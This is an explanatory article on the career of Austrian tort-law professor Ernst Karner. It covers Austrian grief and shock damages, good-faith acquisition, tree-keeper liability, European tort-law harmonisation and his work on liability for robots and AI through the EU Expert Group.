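# Ernst Karner: Career in Austrian and European Tort Law and Path to AI Liability

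## Education, Austrian damages law and the Vienna professorship

Ernst Karner, born in Vienna in 1969, is an Austrian professor of civil law at the University of Vienna. He works mainly on tort law, the law on when someone must compensate another for harm outside a contract, and directs two research institutions in Vienna devoted to it. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, he also served on the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which reported in 2019 on liability for artificial intelligence (AI).

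By 2018 Karner had spent twenty-five years in tort law. When a machine causes harm, a court asks much the same questions as after a road accident: whether anybody was careless, whether the keeper of a dangerous thing must pay even without fault, whether one person is liable for what another did, and who has to prove it. His experience with these questions helps explain that appointment, which can look odd given his earlier writings. *Publikationen* (2025), his own list of some two hundred works, has no title on robots or AI before 2018, but a great many on pain and grief, damaged cars, rating agencies and natural hazards.

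### The basic concepts in one accident

On 16 May 2001, the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, or OGH) decided a case that illustrates most of the legal terms needed here. The judgment also refers to Karner's work. A lorry had hit and killed an eight-year-old girl who was on foot (OGH, 2001). Her parents sued the driver, the keeper of the lorry and the liability insurer.

Their claim against the driver depended on fault liability, which requires that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally. The trial court found no fault on his part, so he owed nothing. Under an Austrian statute on railways and motor vehicles, however, a car's keeper is strictly liable, which means liable for harm from a particular source of danger, here the car, without proof of fault. The only way out relevant here was to prove that the accident was unavoidable. The keeper bore the burden of proof on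 this point, and so would lose if nobody could establish whether the accident was avoidable. The keeper failed to prove that it was unavoidable and had to pay, although no one had shown that the driver did anything wrong. The courts reduced the sum for the girl's own part in the accident, by a quarter at first instance and by half on appeal.

Vicarious liability is a person's liability for harm caused by a helper acting for them, such as an employee. It would have been relevant if the driver had been careless, because the parents could then have asked whether the keeper was also liable for his carelessness. When software replaces the driver, there is no longer an obvious defendant for the fault claim, and the "helper" is no longer a person.

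### From student to author on pain and grief

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Karner studied law at the University of Vienna from 1987 to 1993 and was a research assistant at its Institute for Civil Law from 1993 to 2004. He took his doctorate, with distinction, in 1997. In 1999 he published his first book, *Der Ersatz ideeller Schäden bei Körperverletzung*, on compensation for non-pecuniary loss after bodily injury. Non-pecuniary loss is harm with no market price, such as pain or grief.

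Section 1325 of the Austrian General Civil Code of 1811 (ABGB) grants money for pain to a person who suffers bodily injury. Material on Austrian law from NBI-NGF, the Swiss motor insurance bureau and guarantee fund, describes the payment as a way to buy comforts and relief that offset suffering and lost enjoyment of life. This explanation does not fit a victim in a coma, who feels no pain and can enjoy no comforts. In that case the payment compensates for the massive damage to the personality itself, and courts do not reduce it, since a reduction would reward the defendant for having injured someone so badly. Karner returned to the problem of reduced sensation in a case note of 2006 and an article of 2010.

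The code provides money for a sprained wrist but not for the greater suffering of parents who lose a child. In the 1999 book, Karner took up a proposal by Helmut Koziol, who founded the research institutions Karner later led. Koziol thought that values already present in the code could justify compensating close relatives for purely emotional pain. He relied mainly on § 1331, which in certain circumstances lets an owner claim the sentimental value of a damaged thing. It is hard to defend compensating affection for a possession but not for a child. Karner recommended as a model Article 47 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which lets a judge award relatives an appropriate sum after weighing the special circumstances. This occupied a footnote on page 101 of the book. He had already taken up Koziol's proposal in a 1998 article on a possible turn in the case law, and he returned to it in two short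 pieces in 2001.

### The two decisions of 2001

Austrian lawyers distinguish two kinds of claim by relatives of accident victims. Shock damage is a mental illness that the relative develops because of the accident. Grief damage is mourning, however severe, that a doctor would not call an illness.

The OGH had accepted claims for shock since the mid-1990s, and on 22 February 2001 it held that it makes no difference whether the relative sees the accident or only hears of the death. Traffic rules exist to protect people on the road and not their families at home, but the OGH (2002) explained in a later case that a relative who falls ill has suffered an injury to his or her own health, which the law protects against everyone, and so counts as a direct victim. Whether the injury was wrongful then depends on a weighing of interests. To limit liability, the court requires an especially strong reason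 to hold the defendant responsible, namely that the act was highly likely to cause such a shock in a relative.

Karner approved of the result in a case note, where he also argued that relatives should receive compensation for pure grief, at least where the defendant had acted immorally or with aggravated fault. He argued by analogy from § 1331 and from the code's general rules, which widen the damages a wrongdoer owes as the fault gets worse.

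The OGH cited the note while it was still in press, in its May judgment on the case of the eight-year-old girl. Her father had found her lying on the road. The expert witness classed both parents' grief reactions as normal, with one or two days of severe mental pain, two to three weeks of medium pain and six to eight weeks of milder pain. The appeal court had refused them damages for this pain because neither was ill. By the final stage of the case, each parent was asking for another 40,000 schillings (about €2,900).

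The judges conceded that the existing law was increasingly unsatisfactory and that the line between grief and illness is often hard to draw. They also found it strange that the code takes account of feelings about damaged property but not about the death of a child. In most of the European systems they surveyed, including those of Switzerland, France, Italy and England, relatives could recover something, but in Germany they could not. The judges concluded that the code had a gap, which a court could fill by analogy if it kept the circle of claimants small.

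To decide when relatives can claim for pure grief, the court looked at several provisions that grant money for hurt feelings without bodily injury, for instance after sexual abuse or unlawful detention. It read all of them as requiring aggravated fault, so relatives can claim only if the defendant acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Slight negligence and strict liability are not enough. The parents lost because the driver had done nothing wrong and the keeper was liable only for the danger of the lorry.

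Karner had argued for compensation "at least" in cases of aggravated fault, which he considered the clearest, and had taken the more open Swiss rule as his model. The court allowed compensation "only" in those cases. The idea was not originally Karner's, and the judgment presents him as following Koziol. One of the five judges, Karl-Heinz Danzl, had argued in print that grief without illness is an ordinary risk of life that everyone has to bear alone. Karner and Danzl later taught seminars for practitioners together for more than a decade, and in 2023 they published a joint commentary on this part of the code.

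He also annotated the May decision, and a year later to the day, on 16 May 2002, he lectured judges on shock and grief damages at their training week in Kufstein. He continued to write notes on cases in this area. In one, a bus driver's wife had become depressed over months of living with her husband, whom a serious crash had left mentally ill. The OGH rejected her claim in 2006 because his injuries were not of the gravest kind. Karner's note dealt with the carers of victims who do have such injuries. He argued that if a sudden shock can ground a claim, an illness brought on by looking after the victim must do so too, since lasting strain is often more serious than a passing shock. Rohrer and Spitzer (2013), in *Schockschaden durch die Nachricht von der Verletzung naher Angehöriger*, a published judgment with commentary, show that the court adopted this argument in a later case.

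In 2012 the OGH allowed shock damages after news of an injury, provided the victim really was in acute danger of death or of needing permanent care when the news arrived. Karner disagreed, giving the example of a lorry that rolls over a child who ends up lying unhurt between the wheels. A parent who sees this may still break down. Spitzer built on the example to argue that the test should be what the relatives had reason to fear at the time, because no one who gets such a call can check the medical facts first.

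The sums are modest. Karner's *Trauerschmerz und Schockschäden* (2023), a set of lecture slides, lists €65,000 for the shock of a man who lost his wife and all three children, €20,000 to each parent for grief over a six-year-old daughter, and €9,000 for grief over an adult brother. Gross negligence is still required. According to the slides, Germany, the exception in the court's 2001 survey, introduced a payment for bereaved relatives in 2017.

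### Habilitation and the law of property

Karner completed his habilitation in 2004. This qualification, which follows the doctorate and is based on a second major thesis, is traditionally required to become a professor in Austria and Germany. For his thesis, Karner turned from accident law to the good-faith acquisition of movable property. It was published in 2006 as *Gutgläubiger Mobiliarerwerb*.

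Suppose you lend your bicycle to a friend, who sells it to a stranger and disappears with the money. The stranger honestly believed that the friend owned it. You and the stranger are both innocent, but only one of you can have the bicycle, and the other is left with a claim against someone who has vanished. The law starts by favouring the owner, because a seller cannot pass on a right he does not have. But commerce would suffer if every buyer had to investigate the history of every object. *VO Sachenrecht* (2023), the University of Vienna's property law lecture slides, explains that the law weighs these two interests. In certain defined cases, the buyer's trust deserves more protection, and the buyer becomes the outright owner.

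The requirement of good faith is strict. The OGH (1979) held that the owner must win if the buyer knew, or carelessly failed to know, that the seller had no right to sell. If the buyer did act in good faith, the former owner cannot even demand payment for the use of the thing (OGH 1988). Silvia Weinknecht's later monograph on the parallel problem for land, *Gutglaubenserwerb an Liegenschaften nach §§ 61 ff GBG*, cites Karner's book as the most detailed recent treatment of the rule for movables.

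Karner uses the same method here as in his work on grief, although the subject has little to do with road accidents. He starts with two interests that both deserve protection and looks for the facts that should decide which one prevails.

### A reform of the whole law of damages

In 2002 the Justice Ministry appointed Karner to a working group to draft a new Austrian law of damages. He was 33 and still a research assistant. The following year he and Koziol wrote a 163-page opinion on non-pecuniary loss and its reform for the Austrian lawyers' congress, and in 2004 the university made him an associate professor.

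The group presented its draft in Vienna on 7 June 2005. According to Karner's *Vorträge* (2025), the list of his lectures, he introduced four of its subjects there: compensation for non-pecuniary loss, the reduction of damages (a court's power to award less than the full loss), the burden of proof, and limitation (the period after which a claim lapses). He also wrote the chapter on them in the volume that accompanied the draft in 2006. On non-pecuniary loss, the case law on relatives had just shown how much judges had to develop from scattered provisions. Karner worked on the burden of proof longest, speaking on its function in tort law at a European conference in Vienna in 2009 and in Beijing in 2016, and publishing on it again in 2024.

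Other civil lawyers opposed the draft, and Rudolf Reischauer, Karl Spielbüchler and Rudolf Welser led a rival working group that produced its own proposals. On 28 February 2012 Parliament held an inquiry titled "Reform des Schadenersatzrechts – quo vadis?", where Karner spoke on legislative technique. No new law of damages followed, and Austrian tort law still rests on the code of 1811, which Parliament amends one provision at a time.

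Karner became a full professor at the University of Vienna in 2011. He gave his inaugural lecture, on human rights and the protection of personality in civil law, on 27 May 2013.

### Liability for trees

One of those single amendments fell within Karner's field. The ABGB had no rule on damage from falling trees and branches. According to the report on the bill by the Justizausschuss des Nationalrates (2024), the justice committee of the lower house, the courts had for decades applied § 1319, the rule for collapsing buildings, to such cases. This reversed the burden of proof, so when a branch hit someone, the owner had to show that he had been careful.

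That seems reasonable for a balcony, since people can build balconies properly. But a tree grows, ages and drops branches by itself, and it has value as a living thing. *Baumhalterhaftung*, published by the chamber of agriculture (Landwirtschaftskammer Österreich), says that owners afraid of liability unnecessarily felled trees or cut them back drastically.

Karner lectured to officials on avalanche and torrent barriers from 2008. In October 2019 he spoke about criteria for a differentiated liability at a symposium on tree safety in the Donau-Auen national park, and the talk became a book chapter in 2020. In 2023 he and a co-author, Zsak, published a study on managing dangerous trees in Austria's national parks.

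In January 2024 the Justice Ministry opened a consultation on a draft on liability for trees. In its covering letter, the ministry asked whether tree keepers should be liable only for intent and gross negligence, the same threshold the OGH had set for grief damages (Bundesministerium für Justiz, 2024). Karner submitted a two-page comment. The association of municipalities, Österreichischer Gemeindebund (2024), welcomed the change after what it described as years of negotiations and numerous symposia.

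The new § 1319b took effect on 1 May 2024. It makes the keeper of a tree liable for damage caused by neglecting the care required in inspecting and securing it. Parliament did not adopt the limit to gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is enough, but the injured person now has to prove it. The care required depends among other things on where the tree stands, and the Bundesregierung's *Haftungsrechts-Änderungsgesetz 2024* (2024), the government bill, also includes the interest in leaving trees in their natural state. Trees in forests remain outside the rule. This is the sort of differentiated liability named in the title of Karner's 2020 chapter, but so many symposia and interest groups were behind the law that it would be rash to credit him with it. He published a nine-page analysis of the provision in 2024. The provision does not apply to accidents before May 2024, as the OGH (2025)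 pointed out in April 2025 when it dealt with a claim under the old building rule, so courts will need some time to test it.

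## Leading the Vienna research institutions and working with the European Group on Tort Law

Karner did his European work through three organisations that are easy to confuse. The oldest is the European Group on Tort Law, a group of scholars that drafts common principles of tort law for Europe. Jaap Spier, then a professor at Tilburg in the Netherlands, convened it in 1993, according to *The Work of the European Group on Tort Law* (Koch, 2003), though the Institute for European Tort Law gives the year as 1992. By 2003 the Group had over twenty members, mostly from EU countries, but also Americans, an Israeli and a South African. Israel had experience in turning English case law into a code, and South African law blends English and continental traditions, roughly as a European draft would have to.

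Koziol founded the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law (ECTIL) in Vienna at the start of 1999 to give the Group a secure base for its drafting. ECTIL is an independent association. It is funded partly by supporting members, who pay at least €1,500 a year and receive the yearbook and other publications, according to the programme for its 2026 conference, *25th Annual Conference on European Tort Law*.

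The Institute for European Tort Law (ETL) is a public research body that the Austrian Academy of Sciences now runs with the University of Graz. The Academy started it as a research unit in 2002 and made it an institute in 2008. ETL has won grants from the Austrian Science Fund for larger projects. ETL and ECTIL share an address in Vienna, publish a book series together and support the Group, so outsiders mix them up. Karner and Koziol published a chapter in 2016 explaining what each of the three does.

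### From Koziol to Karner, and after

Koziol ran ECTIL from its foundation until 2016 and also headed ETL for a time, according to the Institute for European Tort Law's *Helmut Koziol*. Karner succeeded him at ECTIL in 2016, having already become interim director of ETL in 2014. The English version of Karner's CV dates his full appointment at ETL to 2015, but the German version from the same month, Karner (2016), *Lebenslauf*, gives 2016.

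University of Graz's *Leitungswechsel* (2023) reports that Monika Hinteregger gave up the leadership of ETL that October and that Barbara Steininger succeeded her. Hinteregger had led both ETL and the university's own centre for European private law for more than ten years. Those years overlap with Karner's, probably because each of the two parent institutions had its own head and Hinteregger was responsible for the Graz side. University of Graz's *Our projects*, an overview written in 2024, supports this reading. It describes ETL's director as a former member of the Commission's Expert Group and a visiting professor at Yantai University in China since 2016, and this can only be Karner.

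Karner's time as director of ETL ended in 2025. Austrian Academy of Sciences Press' *Barbara C. Steininger* lists Steininger as acting director for four months that year, and in December Gregor Christandl, a professor of private law at Graz, became interim director. The staff list of the Institute for European Tort Law now has Christandl at the top, Steininger as deputy and Koziol as honorary research fellow, and no longer includes Karner. He apparently still directs ECTIL, since Statistics Austria's directory entry *European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law (ECTIL)* lists him as director and Steininger as vice-director. An older profile, the Institute for European Tort Law's *Ernst Karner*, gives him both titles but is out of date.

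Both posts also involved publishing. In 2000 Koziol had the idea of inviting tort lawyers from across Europe to report each year on new cases and statutes in their own countries. The first conference took place in Vienna in 2001, and a yearbook followed (Koziol and Steininger, 2026, *Landmark Cases on European Tort Law 2001–2025*). Karner and Steininger edited the twelve volumes covering 2013 to 2024, the last of which has 918 pages. Karner also co-edits the *Journal of European Tort Law*, the first law review devoted to the subject.

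Some of Karner's work took him to China. ETL and ECTIL founded the World Tort Law Society with Renmin University in Beijing in 2012, and Karner joined its executive committee. The two Vienna bodies also have a cooperation agreement with Yantai University, under which Chinese and European lawyers met in 2013, 2015 and 2017. One result was *Tortious and Contractual Liability*, a volume on the border between tort and contract that includes Karner (2021). Another volume, on fault-based and strict liability, followed in 2024, with David Messner-Kreuzbauer as co-editor.

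### How the Group writes a rule

Bernhard A. Koch, an Austrian member of the Group who worked at ECTIL, described the procedure while the drafting was still under way. The Group divides tort law into topics, such as causation or damages. For each topic, the members agree on a questionnaire of abstract questions and invented cases. Members or guests answer it in reports on their own national law. The project leaders write a report comparing these national reports, and the whole Group discusses it at a meeting. Finally, a small drafting committee turns the results into rules and merges them with the rules on other topics.

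The invented cases are needed because legal terms are a poor guide to how a case will be decided. Two countries can both require "fault" and still decide the same accident differently. Countries can also reach the same decision through doctrines that are worded completely differently.

Koch's own topic was strict liability, on which the answers from fifteen countries differed greatly. French law imposed liability without fault very broadly. English law hardly ever did so, even for traffic accidents. Germany had separate statutes that covered some dangers but left out comparable ones, such as motor boats and dams. Koch and Koziol thought none of these could be a model for the others. They proposed a general clause on dangerousness, based on a Swiss reform draft, so that courts would no longer have to look for a statute on the particular machine or activity.

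A majority accepted this at first. The Group then met again with a somewhat different membership and revised the draft substantially. The new clause was narrower. It covered the strict liability that English law already accepted and left each country free to go further. Koch conceded that this might not be ideal, but thought it at least went a step beyond many existing legal systems.

The two Austrians' thinking also survived in the idea that fault and strict liability lie on one scale. The scale measures danger, which depends on how likely harm is and how bad it could be. As danger increases, the law first demands more care, then makes the defendant prove that he was careful. Beyond that point, liability no longer requires fault, and the available defences narrow as the danger grows. The keeper of a domestic animal can typically escape liability by showing that he took all objectively due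 care. A defendant responsible for a greater danger must show the utmost care. In extremely dangerous cases, force majeure (an overwhelming outside event) may be the only defence, and some countries allow no defence at all for nuclear energy.

### The Principles of 2005

The Group published its *Principles of European Tort Law*, a set of non-binding model rules, with a commentary in 2005. Under the Principles, a person may have to pay for harm to someone else if it was caused by the person's own fault, by their abnormally dangerous activity, or by their helper acting within the scope of his functions.

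Fault means intentionally or negligently violating the required standard of conduct. The standard is that of a reasonable person in the circumstances. It depends on factors such as the value of the interest at stake, the danger of the activity and the cost of precautions.

Normally the injured person has to prove fault. Article 4:201 allows a court to reverse this burden in light of the gravity of the danger, measured by the seriousness and likelihood of the possible damage. Under a separate rule, a business that uses helpers or technical equipment is liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output unless it proves that it met the required standard.

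Strict liability under Article 5:101 applies only to activities that create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes all due care, and that are not in common usage. Driving is in common usage, so the parents of the eight-year-old girl killed by the lorry could not have relied on this clause against the keeper and would still have needed Austria's statute on motor vehicles. Article 5:102 leaves such national rules in place and lets courts extend them by analogy to comparable risks, unless national law provides otherwise.

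Karner did not draft the Principles as a member of the European Group on Tort Law. The list of members in the 2005 volume by Busnelli, Comandé and colleagues includes Koziol and Koch for Austria, but not him. He was closely familiar with the project, however. In June 2004, a year before the Principles were published, he lectured in Prague on how they and the Austrian reform draft each dealt with non-pecuniary loss.

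He had joined the Group by 2016, and his documented work for it since then is mostly reports on Austrian law. In *Austria*, a report for the Group's 2019 volume on the border between tort and contract, Karner and Koch (2019) explained that the ABGB, unlike many other codes, regulates both kinds of liability in the same provisions. In September 2022 he commented on misconduct and strict liability at a conference in Geneva on the Principles. The following year the Group began to draft new provisions on strict liability, which its members consider the most urgent part to revise. Critics particularly want a robust strict liability for road traffic, which the compromise with English law had kept out.

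### The burden of proof

At the annual conference in Vienna on 18 April 2009, Karner gave a paper on the middle of Koch's scale, where the defendant must prove that he took care. "The Function of the Burden of Proof in Tort Law" fills eleven pages of the yearbook. The first half sets out the foundations, and the second discusses reversing the burden of proof as a way to tighten liability.

Reversing the burden of proof makes liability stricter in cases where nobody can establish whether the defendant was careless. Suppose that a court can establish this in sixty of a hundred accidents. The burden of proof makes no difference to those sixty. In the other forty, the ordinary rule means that every injured person loses, including those injured by a careless defendant. If the burden is reversed, all forty defendants pay, including those who were careful but cannot prove it. For them the result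 is the same as under strict liability, although the law still formally requires fault.

This is also why lawyers argue about the justification. Ivo Giesen spoke on the same subject at the conference. His paper *The burden of proof and other procedural devices in tort law* examined how the burden relates to presumptions, the standard of proof and duties to supply information, all of which can affect who wins a case. In a later article, *The reversal of the burden of proof in the Principles of European Tort Law* (2010), he argued that a reversal needs normative grounds because it affects the outcome so much. The Principles offer one such ground, the gravity of the danger, but do not specify how grave it must be. One paper from the Geneva conference called for clearer criteria.

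Austria's 2024 law on trees went the other way and returned the burden to the injured person.

### A case from the Digest

The *Digest of European Tort Law*, a series that ETL and the University of Geneva started in 2003, uses real cases, whereas the Principles began with hypothetical ones. Its four volumes cover causation (2007), damage (2011), misconduct (2018) and the limits of liability (2024). Karner wrote the Austrian report on damage for the second volume and led the work on the third and fourth. Forty-four researchers from 28 jurisdictions worked on the fourth between 2020 and 2023, with a grant of €276,392 from the Austrian Science Fund.

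The consequences of a careless act can continue indefinitely, so every legal system has to limit the wrongdoer's liability. The questionnaire for the fourth volume divides this problem into parts, such as whether liability ends at unforeseeable consequences, or whether it extends to "indirect victims", an issue close to Karner's early work on bereaved relatives. National reporters choose decisions on each part, describe the facts and the ruling, and give their own view of it. A comparative report on each part follows, and a further report compares the material with the Principles and another set of European model rules.

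*Digest of European Tort Law* (Winiger, Askeland and colleagues, 2024) includes a Lithuanian Court of Appeal judgment of 13 February 2013. In 2004 a man with paranoid schizophrenia shot and killed a twelve-year-old girl who had walked into her stepfather's flat while the stepfather was about to sell the man a gun. The girl's mother sued the man, the state and the city of Vilnius, arguing that the public mental health service had lost track of him. His last record at the clinic was three years old, and about a month before the killing he had learned that he had cancer, which she said made his condition worse and should have led to psychiatric treatment.

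The first court ordered the man to pay about €43,000 for non-pecuniary loss, which the appeal court cut to about €2,900 in 2009. Both courts dismissed the claims against the state and the city. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2010 and told the appeal court to examine whether the rules on observing psychiatric patients were good enough to catch a dangerous deterioration in time.

The appeal court found that they were. The law allowed doctors to detain a patient against his will only if he posed a real danger of serious harm to himself or others, and the judges thought this properly balanced public safety and patients' rights. The city only organised health care and did not have to supervise individual treatment. The court also looked at the clinics' conduct, although the mother had not sued them. Two hospitals had treated the man in the months before the killing, and no doctor there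 had suspected anything.

The three Lithuanian reporters, Drukteinienė, Kiršienė and Vilčinskaitė, classify this as a case about foreseeability because, on the court's reasoning, a psychiatrist could not have predicted the crime even after seeing the man. The court itself, however, held that the authorities had done nothing unlawful, so the question of how far their liability extends does not arise. A comparison of cases therefore depends a good deal on how each reporter classifies them. The reporters also criticise the judges for stating, without citing a source, that mentally ill people rarely kill or injure others.

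More important for the Group, their commentary shows that since 2007 the Lithuanian Supreme Court has used factors from Article 3:201 of the Principles to decide how far liability extends. The court considers whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the damage, how valuable the protected interest is, and what the violated rule was meant to protect. It follows the wording of the Article closely but never cites the Principles.

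### The dispute over harmonisation

The main objection to a common European tort law is that national courts would interpret the same text differently. Koch took this seriously although he was one of the drafters. Judges applying a new national code can draw on an existing legal tradition to interpret its broad terms, but a European code would have no such tradition. Unless the text made its basic value judgements clear, each supreme court would apply its own, and the law would diverge again. Only the European Court of Justice could then correct this, which Koch considered a long and unpredictable detour. The dispute over strict liability suggests a deeper difficulty, because better drafting cannot resolve a disagreement between countries about whether a careful driver should have to pay damages.

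*European Tort Law: Is it Possible?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, proposes to stop blending national laws and start afresh from five new principles of liability. Koch rejected such a break because existing law contains centuries of experience and a draft that departed from all of it would not be accepted.

The Vienna institutions have mostly responded to the objection by setting a more modest goal. The Institute for European Tort Law wants to lay the groundwork for a debate about a European civil code, but it also promotes "soft harmonization", in which countries voluntarily adopt each other's best solutions. Karner and his fellow editors of the Institute's *Digest of European Tort Law IV* hope that its cases may guide an "organic convergence" of national laws (Winiger and colleagues). In the title of a 2012 lecture, Karner had called the Digest project "An Essential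 First Step towards Harmonisation". The volume also reports that the various national tools for limiting liability often lead to more similar results than their concepts suggest.

There is some evidence that this can work. The Lithuanian Supreme Court voluntarily adopted a European model rule, and the Austrian judges who introduced grief damages in 2001 relied partly on a survey of foreign law. But Lithuania's modern tort law only began to develop after independence in 1990, and it had no decisions on many of the Digest's questions. A German or French court has less need to borrow. The similarity of results was also found for the limits of liability, and it would be a mistake to extend that finding to strict liability, where Koch found England and France at opposite extremes.

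Harmonisation was still an open question after twenty-five years of annual conferences, and a special session, "Harmonisation of Tort Law Revisited", was scheduled for the anniversary meeting in Vienna from 8 to 10 April 2026. Three speakers were to cover different aspects of it. Bjarte Askeland, a Norwegian appeal judge who had edited the fourth Digest volume with Karner, was to speak on court practice, Marta Infantino on whether national statutes had converged over the quarter-century, and Paula Giliker on EU law as a force for harmonisation. Of these three routes, only EU legislation can oblige countries to adopt the same rule, and so far it covers only parts of tort law, such as liability for defective products.

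## Robot liability and the EU Expert Group, 2017–2020

Karner came to robot liability through his work on traffic accidents. On 17 November 2017 he lectured on traffic accident systems at a *Wake Forest Law Review* symposium in the United States. The article that followed, *A Comparative Analysis of Traffic Accident Systems* (Karner, 2018), appeared in April 2018 and presented the first results of a World Tort Law Society project on liability for road accidents around the world.

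The rules on who must pay for car accidents differ widely between countries, and some have replaced or modified liability with no-fault schemes, which compensate injured people whether or not anybody is liable. Karner also took compulsory insurance and social insurance into account, because liability rules alone do not give a realistic picture of who bears the loss. For example, an injured cyclist whose health insurer pays the hospital bill may hardly notice a weak liability rule. Liability rules differ even within the EU. According to *Liability for Intelligent Robots*, an article that deals with autonomous cars, EU law creates some uniformity in motor insurance but not in liability.

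Also in 2018, Karner and Schellerer published an article on liability for railways, buses and aeroplanes. Many countries already impose strict liability for such machines. A lawyer who comes to self-driving cars from this field would naturally first ask whether the absence of a driver changes the keeper's liability.

### The turn to robots

Karner gave his first listed lecture on robots in Münster on 12 April 2018, at a colloquium on EU law and the digital economy. According to the University of Münster's programme (2018), he spoke directly after Koch, in a session on the basis of liability and who should be liable. Two days later the Viennese daily *Die Presse* printed his article "Das Recht im Wettlauf mit der Technologie" (the law in a race with technology). Later that year he spoke on robots and autonomous systems at the European Law Institute's conference in Riga. On 13 December he lectured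 at the Austrian Academy of Sciences on whether the law of damages was ready for the future.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots and AI, looking ten to fifteen years ahead. The Commission published its AI strategy, together with a working paper on liability, on 25 April 2018, less than two weeks after the Münster colloquium. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer 2019), the volume of papers from the colloquium, describes these steps. Staudenmayer was head of the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, so the speakers were addressing a Commission official as well as other professors.

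### The chapter of 2019

Karner contributed the eight-page "Liability for Robotics: Current Rules, Challenges, and the Need for Innovative Concepts" to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. He examines the existing grounds of liability one at a time and then considers what the law might add.

Karner begins with fault. Someone who carelessly chooses, supervises or maintains a robot has to pay for the harm that results, like anybody else who is careless. But even when the user has done all of this properly, a system that keeps learning during use may cause harm that nobody could have predicted, and then there may be no careless person to sue.

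Product liability makes the producer pay without proof of fault, but only for a defect. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 applied to movable things, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as one until a new directive settled the question in 2024. Not every accident comes from a defect. Lohsse and colleagues point out that many of the risks depend on how and how much people use a system, and are hard to trace to anything wrong with the product.

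The chapter's fourth part deals with machines as auxiliaries, or helpers. Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, gives the example of a bank. The bank is strictly liable for the mistakes of a human helper, but if it gives the same task to intelligent software, the prevailing view is that it is not liable, provided it bought the software from a recognised company and used and monitored it according to the instructions. The bank can therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. Wendehorst thinks the better arguments favour applying the rules on helpers to highly autonomous machines as well.

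Karner then turns to strict liability, starting with self-driving cars. Lohsse and colleagues cite him for the point that German and Austrian law in principle applies the same rules to vehicles with and without a driver. According to the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures*, which describes research by Christandl, the owner is likewise liable under Austria's traffic statute. If a computer had been driving the lorry that killed the eight-year-old girl, her parents could have sued the keeper on the same terms.

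Someone knocked over by a cleaning robot in a station hall cannot rely on the traffic statute. Karner titles the next part of his chapter "The need for a general rule for risk-based liability". Risk-based liability is another term for strict liability. At least one of the "innovative concepts" in the chapter's title is an older Austrian idea, since Koch and Koziol had already proposed such a rule for the Principles of European Tort Law.

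Lohsse and colleagues argued that a general rule can cover new risks as they appear, whereas lawmakers who regulate sector by sector are always behind the technology. But they also saw that it is hard to say precisely how great a risk must be for the rule to apply, and that a badly drafted rule could impose strict liability for every use of AI in a smartphone. They preferred to go sector by sector. They thought that lawmakers could probably manage by carefully readjusting the traditional forms of liability, and that completely new concepts were unnecessary.

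Karner also considers whether there is a need for an "e-person", a robot that the law would treat as a person, much as it treats a company, so that the robot itself would owe the damages. The European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider the idea, which had received a great deal of press attention.

### Producer or operator

Gerhard Wagner, a German professor of private law, focuses on the producer in his chapter in the same volume. The driver of an ordinary car decides when to brake, but the manufacturer of an autonomous car decides this in advance through the software, so control moves from the user to the manufacturer. Wagner therefore regards the manufacturer as the "best cost avoider", the party who can prevent accidents most cheaply. If the manufacturer has to pay for accidents, it will invest in better software as long as this costs less than the accidents. In his view,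 users are already liable for their own fault. Wagner's model works less well when hardware and software come from different companies, which he calls unbundling, because control is spread among several producers.

It is also hard to define a defective algorithm. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018), a summary of Wagner's argument, describes two tests. The first compares the algorithm with a human driver in the same situation. But algorithms avoid many accidents that people cause and still cause some that a human driver could have avoided. A car could therefore be much safer than any human and still fail the test in the case before the court. The second test compares algorithms with each other. Only the best one passes, which makes fair competition difficult because every other manufacturer, even a new firm with a good product, bears the full cost of its accidents while the market leader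 pays nothing.

Gerald Spindler of Göttingen argues for strict liability for AI products and deals with users and operators separately. He calls the result "hybrid liability", a combination of contract, strict liability and negligence.

Karner starts from the law on cars, which leads first to the keeper's liability rather than the manufacturer's. The keeper is traffic law's equivalent of the operator, the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its use. An injured pedestrian can identify the keeper from the number plate and does not have to prove that the car was defective. If there was a defect, existing law also lets the pedestrian sue the producer. Whichever of them the law holds liable, the owner probably pays in the end, through the purchase price or the insurance premium. The choice therefore matters less for who pays than for what the victim has to prove and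 who has a reason to make the machine safer.

### The Expert Group and its report

The Commission had set up its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies before it published the AI strategy, and divided it into two formations. One was to help interpret the Product Liability Directive and assess whether it was still adequate. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had the broader task of examining whether EU and national liability rules suited AI and recommending better ones if they did not. This formation is the Expert Group to which Karner belonged.

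CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists fifteen members. Four of them, Karner, Koch, Spindler and Georg Borges, had written chapters for the Münster volume. Wagner was not a member. Austria was well represented for its size, with Koch, Karner and Wendehorst, whom the list counts as both Austrian and German. A law firm and a Spanish university sent observers from the other formation.

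While the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies was working, Karner lectured in Munich in March 2019 on liability in automated traffic, and in October he spoke to a civil law seminar of the Graz court of appeal on liability for the use of helpers. The Group presented *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) at the end of that year. Its 34 key findings are the joint work of all the members and are not attributed to individuals, so it is impossible to say which ones Karner proposed. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues reprinted the report as an annex to a volume they edited in 2023.

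The Expert Group's members found that existing law gives victims at least basic protection. They were concerned that someone injured by a machine could find a lawsuit too expensive, or could receive less compensation than someone injured in an equivalent way by a person.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that operators should be strictly liable, even without fault, in cases such as when a technology runs in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. A robot in a public space is one example. Sometimes there is both a frontend operator, who mainly decides on the technology's use and benefits from it, and a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. With a self-driving taxi, these might be the taxi company and the firm that maintains the driving software. The group said strict liability should then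 fall on whichever operator has more control over the risks.

This is the same kind of liability that Karner discusses for cars, but it is narrower than a general rule. The members tied it to digital technology and thought no single solution could cover the whole range of risks. A general clause like Koch and Koziol's would also apply to a dangerous machine without software.

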